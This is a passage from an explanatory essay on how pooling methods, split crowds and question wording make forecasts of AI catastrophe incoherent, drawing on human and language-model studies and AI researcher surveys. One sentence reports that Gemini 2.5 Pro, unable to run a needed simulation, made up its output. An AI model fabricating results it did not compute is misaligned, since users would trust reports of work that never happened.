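| P(U given B) | 10% | 15% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| P(U given not B) | 1% | 1.03% | 1.01% | 0.59% |
| P(U), combined directly | 4.6% | 3.20% | 3.20% | 1.72% |
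| P(U), recombined from the first three rows | 1.9% | 3.45% | 3.20% | 1.72% |

Both pools are coherent because they combine whole probability distributions. Their estimates of P(U) still differ by almost a factor of two, mainly because Cleo's very small probabilities lower a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic mean. Coherence is not a reason to prefer either estimate.

Linear pooling has the advantage of working on one event at a time. If each person's probabilities for the events in a partition add up to 100%, so do the averages. Medians may not add up to 100%. For example, the medians of Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's probabilities for the four possibilities add up to 98.8%, and larger groups can produce larger errors. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reports that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that bases the group's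 probability for each event solely on people's probabilities for that event and also leaves the forecasts unchanged when everyone agrees on all of them.

The weights must be the same for every event. Giving an economist more weight on questions about revenue and an engineer more weight on questions about software can make the combined probabilities incoherent, even though it seems sensible. In an extreme case, if a group takes its P(U) of 4.8% from Ada alone and its P(not U) of 99.8% from Cleo alone, the two add up to 104.6%. Letting a different crowd answer each question has the same effect as changing the weights between questions.

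The advantage of logarithmic pooling is that if everyone learns that B has happened, pooling their revised forecasts gives the same result as revising the pooled forecast. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* derives the logarithmic pool from this property under certain regularity conditions. The property also means that the P(U | B) column can be pooled by itself. If 30%, 10% and 5% are converted to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of 12.0%, the same as in the table. A linear pool with fixed weights gives 13.7% before anyone learns about B and 15% afterwards. Dietrich and List point out that a mismatch like this lets someone influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

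But logarithmic pooling cannot handle every column separately. Pooling the odds for B alone gives 10.3%, not the 9.9% in the table, and recombining the separately pooled answers gives 1.76% for U, against 1.66% from pooling P(U) directly. The pooled probability of an event depends on how finely the alternatives are divided. In an example by Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling all three outcomes together raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5%. Similarly, splitting "AI catastrophe" into extinction and a recoverable disaster could change the pooled chance of no catastrophe even if no forecaster changed their estimate of it.

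A pooling rule that treats events separately, respects unanimous forecasts and always commutes with learning must be a dictatorship, in which the group's forecast is always one member's forecast. The first two properties require the rule to be linear. A theorem by Albert Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew give for two people, shows that a linear rule always commutes with learning only if one person has all the weight.

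Averaging forecasters' answers to conditional questions can give different probabilities for the same event, depending on which event is the condition. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) average two imaginary forecasters' probabilities for a parent event and their conditional probabilities for its child, which gives the child event a 52.5% chance. When they swap parent and child without changing either forecaster's beliefs and average the new answers, the same event gets a 63% chance. They prove that no rule that pools each table of conditional probabilities separately can avoid such changes in general, unless it always adopts one forecaster's probabilities or ignores unanimous agreement. This is because reversing the order turns an unconditional forecast into a conditional one, so a rule that avoided these changes would need the advantages of both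 linear and logarithmic pooling.

One way to avoid incoherence is to decide in advance which questions are basic. Dietrich and List develop this approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), where a group first pools its probabilities for the basic events and then uses them to constrain the rest. This guarantees a coherent result if the basic forecasts can be made consistent with each other, but the result still depends on which questions are chosen as basic. Averaging gives 3.45% for U if the basic questions are P(B), P(U | B) and P(U | not B), but 3.20% if they are the probabilities of the four possibilities.

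Even when forecasters all give the same probability, the combined estimate should sometimes be different. Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who each give an event a 90% chance, after separate private evidence raised their estimates from something much lower. Together, that evidence should raise the group's estimate above 90%. Linear and logarithmic pooling both leave it at 90%, so for such cases Dietrich and List recommend a method that multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. People who forecast AI catastrophe mostly read the same public arguments, which makes averaging more reasonable, although employees of AI companies may know things that others do not.

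### When a different crowd answers each question

So far the same three people have answered every question, but on a platform, one crowd may forecast B while another forecasts U given B. If Ben answers the question about B and Ada answers both conditional questions, combining their forecasts gives 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 13.2%, almost three times the highest P(U) among the three. If Cleo answers everything, the result is 0.2%, so the choice of who answers which question can change the estimate by a factor of more than 60.

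Any three probabilities for B, U given B and U given not B fit some joint distribution, so the 13.2% doesn't break any coherence rule. A contradiction can arise only when someone also asks about U directly. If Cleo answers that question with 0.2%, her forecast is far below the 12% minimum that Ben's and Ada's answers imply. Leaving out the direct question would hide this disagreement but wouldn't make the 13.2% more representative.

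AI agents often split a job among several language models. Each model answers some of the questions, and the agent copies the answers into one list. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves the general rule that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no constraint links the parts. If a constraint does link them, some list of answers satisfies every constraint within each part but breaks the one between parts. If each model gives its own part of that list, every model is coherent but the combined list is not. The theorem doesn't show how often real forecasters produce such lists.

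Kotawala tested that on 469 sets of linked questions, 67 of them from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered all the questions, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. For each question, Kotawala then kept the answer of one randomly chosen model. Doing this four times for each set gave 1,876 combined sets. Since each model's own answers were coherent, all the incoherence in the combined sets came from mixing answers from different models.

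| Relation between the questions | What coherence requires | Incoherent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Probabilities add up to 100% | 94% |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 66% |
| "A or B" | At least the larger of the two, at most their sum | 43% |
| "A and B" | At most the smaller of the two, at least their sum minus 100% | 33% |

Failures are common where the rule is an equation, because almost any disagreement breaks it. An inequality allows a range of answers. For example, if one model gives A 60% and another gives B 70%, a third can give "A and B" any probability from 30% to 60% without breaking the rule. The failure rate for negation would probably be higher if the random draw didn't give both questions to the same model a quarter of the time. When Kotawala used a fixed assignment, 98.5% of negations failed but only 36% of partitions did, so the exact rates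 depend heavily on which model answers which question.

Kotawala also measured how far each set of answers was from the nearest coherent set. The average distance for partitions was 0.118, which for four events corresponds to a total of about 124% or 76% instead of 100%. Some cases were much worse. In one, four models each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest stock market debut by a US AI startup in 2026, and their probabilities added up to 250%.

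Differences in knowledge between the models explain only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of four different models, between 22% and 60% of the average error remained, depending on the relation. A stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still gave incoherent answers on 97.8% of the partitions, although the average error shrank by 39%. Better forecasters may disagree less, but any disagreement is enough to keep the combined probabilities in a partition from adding up to exactly 100%.

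Averaging solves the problem in these tests. If all four models answer every question and the agent averages their answers, the result is always coherent, because averages of answers that add up to 100% also add up to 100%. This requires four times as many forecasts.

Kotawala also tried three cheaper remedies on partitions, and none was reliable:

- Giving the models web search results raised the average error from 0.260 to 0.283.
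- Telling each model about the whole partition brought the average error down to 0.066, but 53% of the sets still had an error above 0.05.
- Asking another language model to combine the answers left an average error of 0.028, with 15% of the sets above 0.05 and 7% worse than before.

The last two still removed most of the error, even though they had to work out the constraint from ordinary language. The mathematical repair that Kotawala prefers, discussed in a later section, receives the constraint as an input. In another test, a reasoning model that could question the other models repeatedly before submitting its answers produced no incoherent sets in 200 attempts, though it needed almost seven calls per question. A capable coordinator that sees the whole set and keeps checking can evidently produce coherent estimates.

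### From AI agents to human crowds

Kotawala's theorem is about numbers, so it applies whether they come from language models or from people. The failure rates from the experiments may not apply to people, because a single model answered each question, whereas a Metaculus forecast may combine the forecasts of hundreds of people, many of whom answer several related questions. If two large crowds were random samples from the same population, their averages would be close to those of one crowd answering everything, and the probabilities across a partition would add up to nearly the right total.

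People choose which questions to answer, so real crowds are not random samples. Somebody who thinks a condition is absurd may skip the question that assumes it, leaving the conditional forecast to people who take it seriously. According to *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, ordinary averaging requires each expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Human experts may do neither. Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent before mixing them, so human crowds could also introduce contradictions that the experiment removed.

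The largest difference from questions about AI catastrophe is that none of Kotawala's relations involved a conditional probability. The relations were all linear, meaning they only add, subtract or compare forecasts, and averaging coherent answers cannot break such relations. The law of total probability multiplies one forecast by another, P(B) by P(U | B), so averaging can break it, as it did for Ada, Ben and Cleo even though all three answered every question.

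The constraint becomes linear again if the group averages joint probabilities. The group multiplies each person's P(B) by their P(U | B) to get P(U and B), does the same for U without B, and averages the results. The two averages are 2.37% and 0.83%, which add up to the correct 3.20%. Dividing 2.37% by the average P(B) gives the conditional forecast of 13.7%. Because the multiplication has to happen before the averaging, this works only when the same people forecast both the condition and the outcome, and whoever combines the answers can match them by person.

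## Controlled tests of coherence in human and AI forecasters

Ada, Ben and Cleo were each coherent but together produced an incoherent estimate. Real forecasters often break the rules of probability individually. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models. These tests keep the facts the same but change how a question describes an event or which other questions appear beside it.

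### Scenarios that seem likelier than their outcomes

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, describe a test of the conjunction fallacy on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together. The second figure should have been lower, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension.

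Other questions produced smaller effects. The analysts put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. A separate sample of 245 students put the probability of a North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood at 3.1%.

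Each person in these tests saw only one version of each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The results show that people give higher estimates when a description includes a plausible cause. People on forecasting platforms are in the same position when they answer one question without looking at related ones.

A simpler problem shows how much the causal link matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable: that a randomly chosen man, Mr. F., had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer cannot be right, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, Mr. G., only 29% of 90 other students made the error. Stories about AI catastrophe usually have causal links at every step, so they should produce this error.

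Researchers also used the same health survey to test what reduces the error. Students estimated how many men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Version of the question | People | Gave the combination a higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
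| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |
| Percentages, students who had taken a statistics course | 62 | 28% |

The last row suggests that training helps, but those students were also more advanced and came from a different university. Training seems to help mainly when people can see both questions. In the well-known Linda problem, people judge whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist. Statistically sophisticated people answered much like everyone else when they could not compare the two descriptions directly, and did better only in the most transparent versions. The Istanbul analysts had plenty of professional experience but still gave incoherent forecasts when the questions went to separate groups.

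Psychologists disagree about why counts work. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people makes it easy to see that one group contains the other. Critics reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings and that a count removes the ambiguity. Both explanations favour asking for counts. But the benefit may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because the students were thinking about 100 actual men and a forecaster would have to imagine 100 futures.

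Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the mistake, so the error rates in the table are weak evidence of how often people make it in ordinary forecasting.

### Listing the ways an event could happen

In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which covers a wider class of errors. On this theory people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) and s(B) are the support for two competing descriptions, the judged probability of A is

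s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event as a list of sub-cases tends to raise its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose that "an AI catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe by 2100" has 19. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead mentions engineered pandemics, military accidents and "any other AI catastrophe", the support might rise to 1.5, and the probability to 1.5/20.5, or 7.3%. Asking about each sub-case separately and adding up the answers tends to raise the total further.

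Tversky and Kahneman had already found a large effect of this kind. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" also has "n" as its second-to-last letter, but people's estimates of the number of words in the first group were three times as high as their estimates for the second, because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

In support theory, swapping A and B in the formula gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100% however the question describes A. A forecaster could therefore pass this check and still be badly affected by the wording. Dividing the routes to catastrophe into a finer list could also raise their total probability without adding any evidence. This may be part of why the Metaculus forecasts for different causes add up to 105%, although pooling alone could have the same effect.

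Language models sometimes err in the opposite direction. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.3% to two ranges for a stock's return the next day, but 81.7% to the two ranges combined, which is 3.4 percentage points more than the sum of the separate estimates.

### Conditional probabilities and their neighbours

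Confusing a conditional probability with a joint or reversed one can badly distort a product. In the first section's example, the correct product is 6%. It becomes 3.6% if a forecaster answers the conditional question with the joint probability, and 45% if they answer with the reversed probability, P(B | U).

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether confusion between a conditional and a joint probability could explain the errors in their health survey. They asked 55 new students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59%. The students who had committed the conjunction fallacy in the original version had given a significantly lower average, 45%, for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. So they can't all have been answering the conditional question, though some may have been. Tversky and Kahneman suggest a weaker influence, in which the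 conditional probability comes to mind first and raises the joint estimate.

In earlier studies, people's joint estimates generally exceeded the product of their own P(B) and P(U | B). If forecasters of AI catastrophe do the same, a direct question about "automated research and then a catastrophe" will produce a higher number than multiplying the answers to two separate questions.

The evidence on reversed conditionals is thinner. The joint probability equals both P(B) × P(U | B) and P(U) × P(B | U), which means that

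P(U | B) / P(B | U) = P(U) / P(B)

In the example, both sides are about 0.13. Tversky and Kahneman cite their earlier work on pairs of events for which people's judgments break this equation. People may think A is more likely than B, yet judge A given B to be less likely than B given A. This shows that people don't keep the two conditional probabilities consistent with each other, but it doesn't show how often they confuse them.

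Observing a condition is also different from imposing it. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven language models tables of battery tests in which technicians had chosen the charging method. In one table, technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a production line with a higher survival rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro estimated a 67% chance that a battery would last if someone charged it slowly, which is the survival rate of the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer was 60.5%, and the model had given every component needed to calculate it. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake on the same table. Apart from these two answers, all seven models handled the distinction almost perfectly, but the tables supplied every relevant number. A forecaster who estimates the risk of catastrophe "if governments restrict AI research" has no such table, and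 governments may be more likely to restrict research in worlds where AI already looks dangerous.

### Ten checks for AI forecasters

The most systematic early test of AI forecasters is by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated sets of logically related questions, put each question to a model separately, and checked the answers against ten rules. Three of the rules involve conditional forecasts. Two of these are the product rule and the law of total probability from the first section. The other extends the product rule to a chain with another condition, A:

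P(A) × P(B | A) × P(U | A and B) = P(A and B and U)

The remaining rules need no conditional forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event cannot be more probable than something it implies. Four more rules link the probabilities of two events to the probability that both happen or that at least one does.

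Paleka and colleagues allow small departures from exact equality, because a model may give slightly different answers to a repeated question. They imagine a trader who bets against the model's forecasts, and they count a failure only when the trader's guaranteed profit exceeds a threshold. The threshold is roughly the profit available from a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

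The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, are now more than two years old. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, o1-mini failed the product rule 41% of the time, the chain rule 30% and the law of total probability 47%. On questions generated from news articles, it failed them 66%, 54% and 45% of the time. It also failed the simple negation check more than half the time on both sets, so it wasn't especially weak on conditional questions.

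### Newer models, asked separately and together

Recent models still contradict themselves, but how much depends heavily on the model and on how the question is asked. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on forecasts of next-day stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, each model answered 14 questions about overlapping ranges of returns, with a fresh session for each question. They measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the smallest change that would make the set of forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the distance moved by the forecast that moves furthest. Incoherence averaged 0.2 percentage points for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2.

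Most of the further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about two stocks or several days at once raised its incoherence, as did a user's remark that their gut feeling was about 70%. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning had a measurable effect. A news headline about the company, though more relevant, also made the answers less coherent. Averaging repeated answers helped little because 95% of them were identical across five runs. But putting all 14 questions in one request reduced the model's incoherence almost to the level that rounding would cause.

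Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about world events. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each: negation, rewording, and nesting (exceeding a higher threshold cannot be more likely than exceeding a lower one). When models answered the questions in separate chats, they broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered in sequence in the same chat, with their earlier answers visible, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

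Some of the contradictions between separate chats were large. Gemini put the chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date at 60%, and the chance that it would control at least 75% at 80%. It gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and 88% to no such event, a total of 123%. But Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, so the violation rates don't measure how large the contradictions are. One rewording also changes the meaning, because a court can "block" a restriction temporarily without "striking it down". A model can therefore reasonably give the two questions different answers.

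The improvement within one chat shows that these models can apply the rules when the chat includes the related answers, but not that their answers become better. A model can reach coherence by fitting each new answer to the earlier ones, in which case a bad first answer will affect all the rest.

None of the three rules in that part of the study involves a conditional forecast, but the study mainly examines how models revise probabilities when they learn something. This is relevant because P(U | B) is the probability that a coherent forecaster expects to give U after learning only that B happened. In one test, models received invented protein types, the exact probabilities of various measurements for each type, and a series of results. Models that answered without intermediate reasoning did badly. In one example, Gemma gave 64% to a type whose correct probability was 96.7%, but with reasoning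 it gave exactly the correct figure.

In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it made up the output. It assigned a probability of 85% to a type whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it answered 27%. So the models can calculate how to revise their probabilities if they have the right tools. Filbry and colleagues also used a guessing game in which the models had to supply the underlying probabilities themselves, which is closer to forecasting. Reasoning helped there too, but only Gemma stayed mostly consistent, for up to about ten questions.

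The newest test of the law of total probability is the one by Potash, published in October 2026. In one item, newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates, in separate sessions, the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one paper is careful, and the chance of closure if that paper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together as

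0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own estimates of the parts. The gap is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points in both cases. It was 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

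The gaps grew when a claim had several linked parts, and grew again when the records gave evidence in words instead of numbers. When the records stated every probability and a single calculation sufficed, no model had an average gap above 0.06. For claims with several linked parts, Haiku's average gap was 0.38 and Gemini's was 0.17, although the records still stated every probability. When the records for such claims instead used phrases such as "almost always correct", Haiku's average gap rose to 0.80, Gemini's to 0.64, and even GPT-6.1 Sol's to 0.16. Evidence about AI catastrophe is mostly verbal and has many linked parts, so these last figures are more relevant.

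Asking again in different words would reduce some gaps but not others. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference for any model.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence is easy to measure long before a question resolves, so it would be valuable for questions about 2100 if it indicated accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's incoherence with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. In the table, a positive correlation means less coherent models tended to be less accurate. Each cell gives results for two measures of incoherence, first the trader's profit and then a statistical measure.

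| Rule | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Rewording | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

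Only one of the 40 correlations, which cover ten rules, two question sets and two measures, is above 0.9, although Paleka and colleagues highlight correlations that high. It is for the product rule on one question set with one measure, and as the highest of 40 it is probably partly due to luck, especially with only eight underlying models. The two rules that multiply conditional forecasts still did well, with correlations of at least 0.69 throughout. Results were erratic for the law of total probability, which is the most important check for combining forecasts of catastrophe.

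One possible reason is that uninformative answers can pass the weaker checks. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the tests of negation, rewording and total probability. The same forecaster fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Much of the correlation may also reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. A model's errors on a standard test of academic knowledge correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The product rule predicted accuracy better than the test did on both sets. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score across their 15 models, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

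Comparing items within one model controls for differences in general ability between models. In Potash's tests, items with larger gaps had larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error on badly incoherent items was 2.2 to 4.8 times that on coherent ones. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is therefore a good warning that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one to change.

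The models' own decompositions were closer to the truth than their direct answers on only 39% to 49% of items, although the hope behind splitting up a large question is that the parts will yield a better answer. On badly incoherent items, the decomposition was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Making a forecaster coherent doesn't reliably make it accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches and removed every contradiction in two ways. A mathematical adjustment improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts worsened it by 4.0%. A model they trained for the task improved the score by 9.3%, even though it left some contradictions in place. The improvement fell to 2.7% when the model couldn't read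 the reasoning behind the original forecasts, so most of its advantage apparently came from weighing that reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy from their repair method. A later section describes that method and schemes that give more weight to coherent people, such as the one in *The wisdom of the coherent* by Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2024).

### Tests at probabilities near 1%

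Most of the AI tests concern events that are fairly likely and close in time. A contradiction of two percentage points hardly matters at 50%, but it can triple a forecast of 1%. Standard checks can miss this. For an event with forecast p and a negation with forecast r, the measure that Paleka and colleagues use for the trader's guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

and a forecaster fails at 0.01. Someone who gives 1% to a catastrophe and 97% to no catastrophe scores about 0.005 and passes, although the second answer implies a 3% risk. Someone who answers 0.1% and 98.5% also passes, although the two answers imply risks that differ by a factor of 15. The formula is more sensitive near zero than a plain difference would be, but the threshold comes from an example near 50%.

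Incoherence distorts small probabilities more if errors stay the same size in percentage points than if they stay the same size in log-odds. Haiku's average gap of 0.37 log-odds is the difference between 50% and 59%, or between 1% and 1.4%. An error of 1.4% instead of 1% would be tolerable in an estimate of catastrophe. Potash cannot show which pattern holds for small probabilities, because the test includes only items whose correct answers lie between 10% and 90%.

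The few results at low probabilities are more worrying. The Istanbul analysts' two averages, 0.14% and 0.47%, are 1.2 log-odds apart. In the tests by Filbry and colleagues, Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question said the death toll would "reach four figures", a gap of 1.3. Both gaps are more than three times Haiku's average, but they are striking examples that researchers chose to report, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Gemma's answers to the same two questions fell instead, from 20% to 10%, so no single correction for the wording would work for both models.

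Distance in time may affect coherence less than rarity does. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Its incoherence was between 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points at all three distances, with no increase from two years to ten. This was more than three times the next-day figure, but the distant questions also told the model to assume that the company would still be trading, which may account for some of the difference.

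## What surveys and tournaments on AI risk reveal about coherence

The Istanbul analysts each saw only one version of each question, so their contradictions appeared only when the researchers compared groups. Surveys of AI experts often work the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and about 15% of the people it contacted responded. It gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, both to keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording. Two of the results look like clear violations of the rules of probability.

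### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

One group of researchers forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast the full automation of labor, when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The second forecast was 69 years later than the first. It should have been no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

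| Survey | 50% chance of every task (people) | 50% chance of every occupation (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations after the first survey, and it has reappeared in every survey since. It also appears in the raw 2023 responses, which Adamczewski (2024) lists in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it doesn't come from the way the organisers combined the answers. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that every occupation could be automated within 50 years.

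The two questions also differ in that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which makes it a conditional forecast. This could in principle explain the gap. By the product rule, the chance of automating every occupation by 2047 must be at least 50% times the chance that science isn't disrupted. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the chance of automating every occupation did not reach 20% until 2051. A single forecaster with both views would therefore have to put the chance of undisrupted science at 40% or less, and it is hard to believe that AI researchers are that pessimistic about science.

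The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, people in the occupations group forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases could have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and suggest that some people may also have been thinking of physical work or actual adoption.

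Even the same event got different dates under different response formats. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight. Adamczewski also merges tasks with occupations, and takes medians where the original analysis took means, which produces a single 50% date of 2073. That date may be a fair summary of opinion, but anyone who uses it as a condition in a longer calculation will be relying on contradictory answers without seeing them.

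### Extinction through loss of control

The second apparent violation concerns the outcome itself. One version of the question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third kept the first wording and added "within the next 100 years".

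| Cause and period in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not exceed that of extinction from AI advances overall. The deadline lowered the mean and left the median unchanged, as it should have.

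No respondent saw more than one of these versions, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. The organisers assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held nearly the same beliefs. If every researcher would have given loss of control a probability no higher than their answer to the general question, the mean and median for loss of control could have been higher only by chance. The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%, although fewer than 170 people answered each version.

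So at least some researchers would probably give conflicting answers if asked the two questions separately. The survey doesn't show which researchers or how many. Every researcher might be off by three points, or one in ten might be off by 32. It also doesn't show whether they would keep both answers after seeing the questions side by side. Some may have read the second version as asking how likely extinction is *if* people cannot control AI, and that conditional forecast can be higher without being incoherent. The second version also names a cause, and naming a cause raised estimates in Istanbul.

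### Checks on the same person

Random assignment is unnecessary when the same people answer both questions. All respondents were also asked to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was again 5%, and Grace and colleagues consider the answers close to those for the extinction questions.

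The means are harder to reconcile. Respondents gave the worst outcome an average of 9% on the assumption that such machines will exist, but those who got the general extinction question gave extinction or disempowerment an average of 16.2% without that assumption. By the law of total probability, these averages imply a risk from AI above 16.2% in futures where the machines never exist, which few people can believe. Some respondents may have counted permanent disempowerment as a milder outcome, such as "on balance bad". The format may also have lowered the 9% figure, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one. The published averages can't show how many people contradicted themselves, but the anonymised individual answers, which the organisers have released, could.

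Data cleaning did reveal contradictions in some individuals' answers. The questions about dates asked for three points on a curve, and an event cannot be less likely by a later date than by an earlier one. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report discarding 555 answers from 206 people, about 7% of respondents, because the probabilities fell over time. They discarded another 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere. Those people had apparently treated three overlapping periods as if they were separate and covered every possibility. Removing these answers is reasonable, but it makes the published curves more coherent than the full set of responses.

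AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but its results do not appear to have been published. Grace said in July 2025 that they should be out soon, replying to a request for newer data by AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Other organisers have asked different people similar questions and got very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general extinction question for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, whereas only 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least 10%.

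People who choose to attend an event or to forecast AI progress differ from researchers in general, so the groups' estimates can differ without being incoherent. But combining one survey's date for human-level AI with another survey's estimate of the danger that follows is risky.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

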